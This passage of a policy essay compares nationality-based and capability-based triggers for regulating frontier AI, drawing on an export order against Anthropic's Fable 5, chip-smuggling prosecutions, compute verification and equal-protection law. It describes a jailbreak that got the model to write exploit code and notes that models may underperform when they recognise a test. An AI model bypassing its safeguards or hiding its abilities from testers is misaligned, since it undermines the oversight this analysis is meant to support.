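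He withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Under the conditions listed in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic would search for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and contribute to standards for later models. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments requires Anthropic to check anyone's nationality.

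### The dispute over the jailbreak

The administration blamed Anthropic. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's concerns. Administration officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a White House official told Politico that the government had turned to the controls only as a last resort, after "begging" Anthropic for hours to cooperate. The Next Web mentions a reported fear, based on anonymous sources, that a group linked to China might reach Mythos 5 through the jailbreak.

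Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything and disputed the danger. It said the technique had revealed a few software flaws and, in one case, had led Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models. All eight could write the same code, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5, and a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but its claim is specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The administration's claim is harder to assess because the administration does not seem to have published technical evidence. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns, though the company had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests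 more often, and these then go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's and the administration's accounts are both about what Fable 5 could do once someone bypassed its safeguards. If Anthropic was right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could get from Kimi K2.7. If the administration was right, an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The fix was also technical and applied to users of every nationality.

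The order's wording probably had more to do with the law than with the danger. Export law gave Lutnick a power he could use the same afternoon, and Just Security suggests that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have to rely on private orders like this one. Export law could still allow a more technical trigger. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that cause concern and publish a control that applies to every developer whose models have them.

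### Users, staff and training runs

The order shows that an AI company could not sort a huge number of users by nationality within hours, but it is much weaker evidence about whether officials could apply a nationality trigger to training. Anthropic had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people, and a company may know little more about a user than an email address and a payment card. A frontier training project has a few hundred or a few thousand staff, and their employer knows who they are. American employers must already record whether each new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work. Anthropic could presumably have identified its foreign employees fairly quickly, though it would then have had to work without them.

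A cloud company is in a similar position with its largest customers. Anyone who wants to rent 30,000 advanced chips will probably negotiate a contract over weeks or months, which leaves time for checks. But such a customer also has the money and the motive to set up a convincing front.

A late check is harder to remedy when a customer is training a model than when it is using someone else's. Anthropic could cut off its users in an evening because it held the weights. But if officials discover a customer's real owner only after a training run, the customer may already have copied the finished model to its own computers.

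### What a nationality check requires

A cloud company cannot work out nationality from the details it normally collects. An IP address suggests where a customer is, but software can disguise it, and location does not establish citizenship. A driving licence proves identity but usually not citizenship. A passport shows citizenship, but its holder may be exempt because they have a green card, so the company would also have to check immigration papers. Even then, it would know only who opened the account, and someone else might be using it.

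Business customers are harder to check. Many use an AI model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company's foreign staff, contractors or affiliates may then use the model indirectly through a sales tool or programming software. The provider may see only a request from the customer's account. To obey a nationality rule, every business customer would have to work out which of its people can reach the model, and the provider would mostly have to trust the answer.

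The next task is to find out who owns the customer, which the cloud rule proposed by Commerce in 2024 would have required. Suppose a Chinese investor owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, and the holding company owns 40% of an American start-up:

0.60 × 0.40 = 24%

The investor's indirect share is just below the proposal's 25% ownership test, but the investor controls the holding company and, through it, perhaps the largest block of votes in the start-up. A careful provider would catch this by asking who has substantial control, but the answer depends on shareholder agreements that only the customer can supply. Public registers don't always help, because in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring companies formed in the United States to report their owners to a federal register.

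Subsidiaries add another step, because some rules depend on the ultimate parent. Under the chip rule of November 2026, a data centre has to know where its customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. This is easy to establish for a well-known company based in Shenzhen, but harder if the directors meet in Singapore and nearly all the engineers work in Shenzhen, or if the parent recently moved its headquarters.

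Finally, the customer may be a reseller, and may sell to another reseller. The data centre then depends on both to identify the people who use the chips.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers identity checks technically straightforward for a single cloud company. Coordination is harder, because a customer refused by one provider can go to another or split its work across several providers and countries. Providers could warn one another, but they would have to share customer information with competitors.

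These checks need not add much to the cost of a large training run. Investigating a suspicious DNA order costs an estimated £73, and tracing a chain of companies across several countries would cost more. But even several thousand dollars is tiny compared with the price of renting tens of thousands of chips for three months. The cost becomes a serious problem if the rule covers every foreigner who wants to host a website.

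### Lessons from chip smuggling

The best official evidence of how people hide the real destination of AI equipment comes from chip smuggling cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the largest alleged scheme. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the final user of servers meant for customers in China. The company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

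The manufacturer did make checks, but according to the indictment, the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replicas for its auditors to inspect and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant. The broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in November. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The manager is still at large.

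The quantities are large enough to matter for frontier AI. If each server held eight chips and cost between $300,000 and $500,000, $510 million would buy roughly 8,000 to 14,000 chips. Ten thousand chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 could perform 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold, in under ten months.

The five American cases that EconoTimes compares have 14 defendants and involve buyers that looked legitimate, shipments through Southeast Asia and altered packaging. In one, the official buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors said this scheme got 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China before police disrupted two further shipments. In another case, the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the United States because the stated destinations did not then need a licence. Taiwanese prosecutors have separately alleged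 that 74 of 130 advanced servers ended up in China.

Sellers sometimes notice suspicious orders. The Daily Signal describes a complaint accusing three people of trying to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of Thai companies. Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off federal investigators, and the purchases fell through. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia calls this proof that its checks work, but it shows only that they worked once. Super Micro's own co-founder is accused of running a much bigger scheme.

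These cases don't show how often foreign developers hide their origin. Prosecutors bring smuggling charges only when they think somebody lied, so nearly all their defendants will always be liars, and they miss the smugglers who lie well. The cases do show that people can hide the destination of equipment on a scale that matters, and that a buyer with convincing papers may pass several inspections. A nationality check still has some value when it fails, because prosecutors can bring charges over the false document.

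Renting chips takes less deception than smuggling them, since the chips don't have to cross a border, and for years it took none. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have been training models on advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The November rule gives those companies a reason to hide who they are. Data centres already serving them have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so it is too early to know how many will apply, turn the customers away, or accept them under a new company name without asking questions.

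### Checking how much compute a developer used

Ansari reviews 20 ways of monitoring AI hardware, verifying how people use it or enforcing limits on it. The European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on figures that developers report, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

Cloud companies already keep records that would help, because they charge for chips by the hour. An official could use the records to estimate the compute in a training run:

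operations = chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 30,000 H100s for 100 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format that developers often use for training, and a large run might achieve 40% of that:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) = 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

This is just above the American threshold. If the run achieved only 35%, the total would be 9.1 × 10^25 and the developer would be exempt. Some runs also use a less precise number format that makes the chip about twice as fast. The records would therefore expose a developer who reported a tenth of the true figure, but not one who understated it by 10%. That is accurate enough for a first filter, because a model slightly below the threshold is about as dangerous as one slightly above it.

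Each provider's records cover only its own machines. A developer that splits a run between two providers may stay below the reporting level at both. One that owns its data centres does not appear in any provider's billing records, so officials would have to ask the chip sellers what it had bought, then inspect the site.

Software can also try to recognise training from the way a group of chips uses power and exchanges data. In one test it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs a year, of which 200 are AI training. If the software is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it will flag 190 of the training jobs and 490 other jobs, and staff will have to examine all 680. Ansari also warns that nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who deliberately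 disguise their work.

Electricity use can also help inspectors find a large undeclared data centre, because a big training run draws a lot of power steadily for weeks. But inspectors can't distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing by electricity use alone, and Ansari found no published estimate of how many false alarms this method would produce.

Inspectors could check where a chip is by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least thirty thousandths of a second. According to research that Ansari cites, the system would need a few dozen servers around the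 world and cost less than $1 million over several years. The system could have exposed many of the smuggled servers. It would not identify a Chinese company renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where its owner said it was.

Several stronger methods are still research projects. One would work like a spot check in an audit:

1. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular points during training, along with a record of the data used between them.
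2. The inspector picks a stretch between two copies at random.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats that stretch of training.
4. If the result doesn't match the second copy closely enough, the developer's account of the run is wrong.

One proposal is to verify that a declared training run happened as described, without repeating all of it. Nobody has yet developed a way to do this that is both efficient and provably secure. Another proposal is to build a tamper-resistant meter into each chip. H100 chips already count their own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and someone who controls the machine's basic software may be able to interfere with them.

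Even a perfect meter could not measure chips that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. The search has to cover both secret work in known data centres and secret data centres, much as nuclear inspectors in Iraq had to consider hidden buildings as well as declared ones.

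Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent checks. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start these last three with fairly little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Developers could probably evade the technical checks until researchers solve a long list of problems.

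The proposal is for rules on large-scale computing, by which Baker and colleagues mean thousands of chips running for several months. By the formula above, the biology model Evo 2 needed the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s running for two months. Better verification would make a compute threshold harder to cheat, but small, dangerous projects would still fall below it.

On-site inspection is possible today without new technology, although it takes a lot of staff and can't be continuous. The replica servers show that inspectors should switch machines on instead of just counting them. A developer trying to appear below a compute threshold would want inspectors to see fewer working chips than it had, the opposite of what the alleged smugglers wanted. Purchase records would help inspectors find the hidden chips, because those chips would have a seller.

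### Testing what a model can do

To find out what the underlying model can do, officials need a version without the safeguards, because a tester who asked Fable 5 to attack a network would mostly have measured its classifiers. Developers may not want to send the version without safeguards to a government office, where someone might steal it, so testing it at the company can be safer.

Chance can also hide an ability. Kimi K3 completed its simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, the chance that it would fail five times in a row is:

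0.9^5 = 59%

A tester who stopped after five attempts would therefore probably have recorded that the model could not do it. More attempts reduce this error but make testing slow and expensive, and no number of failures can show that a better method would also fail.

The same problem affects tests of safeguards. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable 5's protections. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. The government learned of Amazon's narrower technique within three days of the release. Anthropic had said beforehand it expected people to find some jailbreaks, and Amazon's may have been minor. A government that blocked every model with any known jailbreak would probably block them all.

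Tests are also less reliable if the model recognises them as tests, or if the developer would prefer a low score. Nearly all these problems make a model look less capable than it is, so a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. A model that fails to break into a realistic network, for example, might have succeeded with more time.

Baker and colleagues add that verifying a model's score does not establish how dangerous the model is. Officials could be certain that a model scored below the limit on a test of biological knowledge, but the test they chose might be a poor measure of who could make a weapon.

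Comparing models can answer the narrower question of whether a new one adds anything to what people can already get. Anthropic tested eight other models for this purpose. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are now drafting a standard for judging jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they require, and how easy they are to discover. An agreed scale would have been useful on 12 June, but this one is still a proposal, and companies that sell AI models are writing it.

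Testing can be reasonably quick when the developer cooperates. By 30 June, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. An uncooperative developer could take much longer to provide the right version of a model.

### Cost, error and delay

Nobody seems to have published comparable costs for all these checks, so most of the costs and delays in this table are rough judgements. The estimates for chip location and metering come from Ansari's review.

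| Check | Available now? | Cost | Main error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | Yes | Low per customer, high for millions | Identifies the account holder, who may not be the user | Minutes to days |
| Ownership | Yes | Moderate | Misses front companies and informal control | Days to weeks |
| Reported compute | Yes | Low | Depends on the developer's honesty | None, since an estimate exists before training |
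| Cloud and chip records | Yes, mainly for rented chips | Low | Imprecise near the threshold; misses split runs | Days, once training has begun |
| On-site inspection | Yes, on a small scale | High | Misses undeclared sites | Weeks |
| Chip location | Nearly | Under $1 million over several years | Finds the chip but not the person renting it | Almost none, once chips support it |
| Capability tests | Yes | High | Usually understates ability | Weeks, after the model exists |
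| Meters inside chips | No | Unknown | Untested against determined cheats | About five and a half to eight years until wide use |

For large training runs in known data centres, a compute trigger looks easier to enforce than a nationality trigger. A cloud company needs accurate records of chip use to bill its customers, whereas most of what it knows about a customer's owners comes from the customer. A developer can lie about its chip use as well as its owners, but 30,000 working chips are harder to hide than a shareholder.

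A nationality trigger works better for small projects, where compute records are no help, and for controlling what a company's own staff can access. It is also quicker to impose. Lutnick's order took effect the day he sent it, while a capability test of the same model would have taken at least days. But that speed also meant that users of every nationality went 18 days without Fable 5, including Americans, whom the order was not supposed to affect.

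Abroad, both triggers depend on companies and governments that Washington does not control. Meters inside chips could eventually help, since they would travel with the hardware. Ansari cites estimates that developing them would take 18 months to four years and getting them into enough data centres another four years, so they would not be in wide enough use until between late 2031 and 2034. Governments could require the meters fairly easily now because so few companies make advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this may change before the meters are ready.

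## Which approach is fairer and easier to justify?

As written, the June 2026 order applied equally to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic and a Chinese intelligence officer, but left an American criminal free to use both models. A law that singled out foreigners for oversight of training would be open to the same objection.

### The argument for a nationality trigger

Supporters of nationality rules usually point to hostile governments. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

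1. A state owes its own citizens more protection than it owes other people.
2. Some foreign governments can force their companies and citizens to help them.
3. A developer's nationality therefore helps to predict whether its work is dangerous.
4. Domestic developers already answer to other laws.

Most people accept that governments have special duties to their citizens. But a duty to protect Americans is a reason to scrutinize anything that threatens them, and a model trained in Ohio may threaten them as much as one trained in Shenzhen. The philosopher Robert Goodin also pointed out in 1988 that a state may impose some burdens on its own citizens that it may not impose on foreigners, such as conscription. A supporter of a nationality trigger can reply that citizens' interests at least come first in a conflict, so a government may put some burden on foreigners to make its citizens safer. That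 seems right for modest burdens, but it doesn't explain why only foreigners should carry them.

China's intelligence law is the usual example of state compulsion. Foreigners can make a similar complaint about the United States, whose government cut them off from two American models with one letter. But American companies can take legal action against their government. According to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), Anthropic did so after the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. This difference supports closer scrutiny of companies under the control of a few governments. It is a much weaker reason to scrutinize individuals, because an engineer who has lived in California for ten years can ignore the Chinese government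 more easily than a company in Shenzhen can, unless officials threaten relatives back home.

Nationality can predict risk and still be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose American laboratories employ 10,000 researchers, 1,000 of them from a hostile country. One in 500 of those 1,000 secretly works for a foreign government, compared with one in 5,000 of the other researchers. The hostile country's nationals are ten times as likely to be spies, but a rule that excluded all of them would remove two spies and 998 innocent people, and leave about two spies among the other 9,000.

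A supporter might answer that security checks always inconvenience innocent people. That is a good defence of extra interviews, but exclusion is harder to justify because it may end an innocent researcher's career, whereas an interview takes an afternoon. The same statistic can therefore justify an interview without justifying exclusion. Officials can also replace nationality with better information. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that under one provision of the American arms-export rules, nationality alone does not prohibit access. Employers can screen people for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business there.

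Domestic developers are subject to other laws, but these mostly apply after harm has occurred. A company cannot pay damages larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters. Supporters of a nationality trigger can fairly say that this threat is even weaker for developers abroad, but a foreigner working in San Francisco faces the same threat as an American.

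### The argument for a capability trigger

The argument for judging projects by what they produce starts from the principle that like cases should be treated alike, so developers of equally dangerous models deserve equal scrutiny. Critics reply that danger also depends on who owns the model, so a Chinese military laboratory and a Californian start-up with identical models are not like cases. The critics are right about deliberate misuse, but the owner's nationality makes little difference to the risk of accidents.

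A government can also state a capability threshold in advance. A developer can work out whether its next model will pass 10^26 operations and plan accordingly, but it cannot change where its founder was born. The exact figure is arbitrary, because nobody can explain why a run of 10^26 operations needs watching and one of 9 × 10^25 does not. People accept equally arbitrary speed limits and voting ages because they are public and apply to everyone, and because falling just on the wrong side of them rarely does serious harm. The same reasoning supports a duty to file reports but not a ban, which could ruin a developer only slightly over the threshold.

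Governments don't have to publish their capability thresholds, though. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an American executive order of June 2026 that invites companies to show certain models to the government before anyone else sees them. The threshold for choosing those models is classified. The EU can demand access to models, but its powers to do so are public, in the AI Act. RUSI asks who sets such tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are placed in the wrong one. A published list of foreign countries would meet the demand for published criteria better than a secret capability threshold does. The secrecy is easier to tolerate because the American preview is voluntary, although a company that has seen the June order may doubt how voluntary it is.

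Rules that apply to everyone restrain the people who write them. In a 1949 case about advertisements on lorries, Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court argued that the best practical protection against arbitrary government is to require officials to impose on everyone the rules they would impose on a minority. If members of Congress regulate every large developer, they will hear complaints from American companies and the voters who work for them. They face less opposition when they burden only foreigners, who cannot vote. But governments often exempt themselves from general rules, which weakens this argument. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

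Another complaint is that oversight favours large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over bigger budgets. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year. A run of 30,000 chips for 100 days, which would just pass 10^26 operations, takes 72 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that is $144 million, so compliance would add about 1.4%. The biology model Evo 2 needed the equivalent of about 1,000 chips for two months, or roughly $3 million at the same price, so compliance would add nearly 70%. The complaint is therefore serious only if the threshold is low, but a high threshold would miss models like Evo 2. Lawmakers could give small developers lighter duties or pay for their tests.

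Regulators also depend on developers for most of their measurements, so a dishonest company may escape oversight by reporting a lower figure while an honest one remains subject to it. Nationality rules have the same defect. RUSI worries more about governments pressuring companies. Without shared standards for access, each company has to negotiate alone with a government that may also be an important customer. A company that the Pentagon has just labelled a risk is poorly placed to refuse a request. A published threshold with fixed duties would leave officials less room for such pressure.

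The countries that lead in AI would probably set any international threshold. If their companies had already trained models with 10^27 operations, they could agree to require a licence for every new run above 10^26. They would keep their own models while latecomers had to ask permission, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons. This is a strong objection to a licensing scheme that ignores existing models, but it is weaker if the duties cover those models too, because the leaders would then come under oversight first and no country would have a permanent privileged position.

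### American law on treating foreigners differently

American courts are much stricter with states than with the federal government over laws that treat foreigners differently. In *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania rule that denied certain welfare payments to foreigners and an Arizona rule that made them wait 15 years for some benefits. It held that lawful foreign residents are entitled to the equal protection of state law and called classifications based on alienage "inherently suspect" (quoted in an extract from Oxford University Press). A state can keep such a rule only if it is closely tailored to a compelling purpose, and few rules survive that test.

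A law that excludes only some foreigners can also be struck down. In 1977 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a New York rule that barred some resident foreigners from student aid, even though they could get it by applying for citizenship or declaring that they intended to apply. States have more freedom to exclude foreigners from jobs that involve governing, such as policing. But *Rights of Non-Citizens Under the Equal Protection Clause*, a teaching page from the University of Missouri-Kansas City, notes that this exception has limits, and that in 1984 the Court would not let a state bar foreigners from becoming notaries. So California could hardly limit SB 53 to developers who are foreign citizens living in the state.

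Congress has far more freedom to treat foreigners differently from citizens. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that let foreigners join federal medical insurance for older people only if they were permanent residents and had lived in the country for five years. The Court observed that Congress regularly makes rules for foreigners that "would be unacceptable if applied to citizens". The decision relied on Congress's power over immigration, so it doesn't automatically cover a law on training AI models, but judges also tend to defer to Congress and the president on national security.

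Whether a nationality rule survives in court can depend on which part of the federal government makes it. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong*, decided the same day as *Diaz*, the Court struck down a Civil Service Commission rule that kept foreigners out of most federal jobs. The Court thought that a personnel agency could not rely on foreign policy reasons outside its responsibilities. President Ford soon imposed much the same rule by executive order. The Commerce Department is better placed than the Commission was, because Congress has told it to control exports for reasons of national security.

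Foreigners outside the United States generally cannot rely on the American constitution, so a user in Paris would have had no equal-protection claim against the June order. For companies, the closest precedent is probably the TikTok case of January 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required the app's Chinese parent to sell it or see it banned, because the Chinese government might obtain data on 170 million Americans. Congress had named a specific risk and a specific kind of foreign control. A law covering every foreign developer would be harder to connect to such a risk.

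A separate law on hiring, section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code, forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents. It makes an exception where another law, a regulation or a government contract requires the discrimination. The export rules do not require it, because they do not count any of these groups as foreign persons. A laboratory that turns away a green-card holder "because of export controls" is therefore mistaken about what those controls require. Section 1324b does not protect a Canadian on a work visa against discrimination by citizenship status.

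According to the Justice Department, General Motors combined its export checks with its checks on permission to work, and required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before it would employ them. In April 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000. The department also sued SpaceX that year, alleging that it had wrongly used export law as a reason not to hire refugees, but dropped the case in 2025 under the Trump administration. A nationality trigger for AI would create the same temptation to discriminate, because the easiest way for a nervous employer to comply is to avoid hiring anyone whose background seems foreign.

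### The Belmarsh case in Britain

British judges have considered whether a government may use nationality to decide whom to treat as a security threat. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament let ministers detain, indefinitely and without trial, foreign terrorism suspects whom they could not deport. Several men held under this law, mostly in Belmarsh prison in London, challenged it. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for them by eight to one.

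The judges accepted that Britain faced an emergency. But some British citizens posed a similar threat, and the government had not found it necessary to lock them up. The judges could not see why it needed to detain foreign suspects if it could manage British ones by other means. They declared the power incompatible with human rights law because it was disproportionate and discriminated by nationality. Parliament replaced it in 2005 with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts and applied to citizens and foreigners alike.

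By the same reasoning, a government that watched only foreign AI developers would have to explain why domestic developers with equally capable models did not need watching. But the Belmarsh case concerned indefinite imprisonment, and a court would probably accept a weaker explanation for a duty to file reports. Arguing for equal treatment also carries a risk, since Parliament responded to the ruling partly by extending restrictions to people who had not faced them before.

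### The China Initiative

The best evidence on the side effects of country-based enforcement comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to stop China from stealing trade secrets and technology. The department directed prosecutors to look at China first, but they still had to prove ordinary crimes, so the initiative was not a nationality trigger in law.

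The department never published a complete list of cases, so *MIT Technology Review* compiled one in December 2021. It found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, but that figure understates the prosecutors' success, because many of the others lived in China and had never come to court. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Many of the rest accused academics of hiding their Chinese affiliations on grant applications and other forms.

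Some of the China Initiative's prosecutions failed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an American citizen and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen at the University of Tennessee, after a jury failed to agree. Other prosecutions succeeded. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard, of lying about his Chinese funding, and the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun got 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets. The initiative was created to prosecute cases like Xu's, but Chen's case shows how attention to a foreign country can spread to citizens whose families came from there.

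When the department ended the initiative, its head of national security, Matthew Olsen, said a review had found no evidence of racial bias in its decisions. But he thought the name and the grouping of cases had created a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

In 2023, Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, and four colleagues published a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. The scientists answered between December 2021 and March 2022, as the initiative was ending.

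| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Were afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Now avoided applying for federal grants (among those who had held one) | 45% |
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

Worried scientists may have been more willing to answer the survey, and there was no matching survey from before 2018 to compare it with. Some of the fear also came from anti-Asian violence during the pandemic. Xie and colleagues separately tracked scientists' careers through the addresses on published papers. They found that a growing number of Chinese-origin scientists were moving from the United States to China, although the rise had begun years before the initiative. The survey is good evidence that many scientists were frightened, but weaker evidence of how many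 left because of it.

### Foreign researchers in American AI

A similar effect in AI could harm research in the United States. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were born or educated abroad. A nationality trigger would cover fewer people, because the figure includes Americans who studied overseas and immigrants who have become citizens or permanent residents. Even if only half of the 70% were still foreign persons, an order like the one in June would shut out about a third of the country's leading researchers.

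Administration officials considered a similar rule, according to reporting in *The Information* that Just Security summarises. They discussed barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but left the idea out of the June executive order after companies objected. China also recruits leading researchers from abroad, including people with no previous ties to it. A rule meant to keep American methods away from China could therefore persuade some of the people who developed them to move there. Nobody knows how many would go, and some would probably choose Canada or Britain, but border controls can't stop researchers from taking years of experience with them.

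Excluding foreign staff might also make a laboratory less safe. If the people barred from a model include those who test it for dangerous abilities or build its safeguards, the laboratory has to replace them or release the model with less scrutiny. Just Security recognises that some tests, such as those on biological weapons, may produce controlled information, so a laboratory may have to keep certain employees away from that work. That is a reason to restrict a few tasks rather than exclude all foreign staff.

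### How other governments see nationality rules

America's allies objected to the June order mainly because it treated them as foreigners. A European Commission spokesman accepted that powerful models raise serious security concerns, but said measures to deal with them "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, 2026, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*). She and the EU's trade commissioner had used almost the same words in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in its middle tier for chip exports.

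Britain asked for an exemption from the order, but a source told the *Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban as AI 'kill switch' fears grow*). Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the order for everyone than for allies alone. Treating all countries alike avoided a dispute over which allies qualified, but it also meant that Britain gained no advantage from its decades of sharing intelligence with Washington.

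Other leaders drew conclusions about which AI to buy. Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, report that France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced an AI tool for the civil service based on technology from the French company Mistral. He said France could not depend on "the goodwill of certain partners". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also warned against relying too heavily on particular models, and the Canadian developer Cohere reported a "huge" amount of new interest. DW reports that France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said Europeans would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, and that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access.

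Some of this was opportunism. French politicians wanted to support Mistral long before June, and a company with a rival product naturally welcomes the news. Europe also has few alternatives in the short run. The German economist Clemens Fuest, quoted by DW, estimates that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States. Poorer countries may find it easier to switch to free Chinese models. RUSI points out that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If so, a rule meant to keep dangerous abilities from foreigners could lead some foreigners to use models that Washington cannot monitor or withdraw.

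The administration used developers' nationality again in September, this time to decide which government could test a model first. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies". By October it had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request would have delayed work that also protects Americans, such as the institute's tests of Fable 5's safeguards.

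China has opposed chip controls from the start. In December 2022 it complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the United States replied that the WTO could not judge questions of national security. In 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. The Dutch government, which had agreed to restrict exports of chip-making machines, tried to be less provocative. Its 2023 rule required a licence to export certain machines anywhere outside the EU and did not mention China. Beijing objected anyway, because Chinese customers were clearly the ones likely to be refused. Neutral wording adds little to a rule's legitimacy if officials apply the rule to only one country.

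### How other governments see capability rules

The EU's AI Act has had the opposite problem. Its wording is neutral, but most of the companies above its compute threshold are American. Vice-President JD Vance complained in Paris in February 2025 about foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that helps developers comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, so the largest American developers evidently found the rules tolerable despite their government's complaint.

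It is easy for Europeans to support capability rules while most of the burden falls on other countries' companies, just as it is easy for Americans to support nationality rules. But an American developer that dislikes the European threshold can show that the figure is too low, or that its model is safer than the figure suggests. A British user cut off by the June order could make no similar argument, because the order did not depend on anything the user had done.

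China also says it favours rules based on risk. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing systems according to their level of risk, and opposed forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. This stated position gives Washington a possible starting point for talks, which a list of hostile countries does not. But the initiative does not show that Beijing would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

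## How can capability and nationality be used together?

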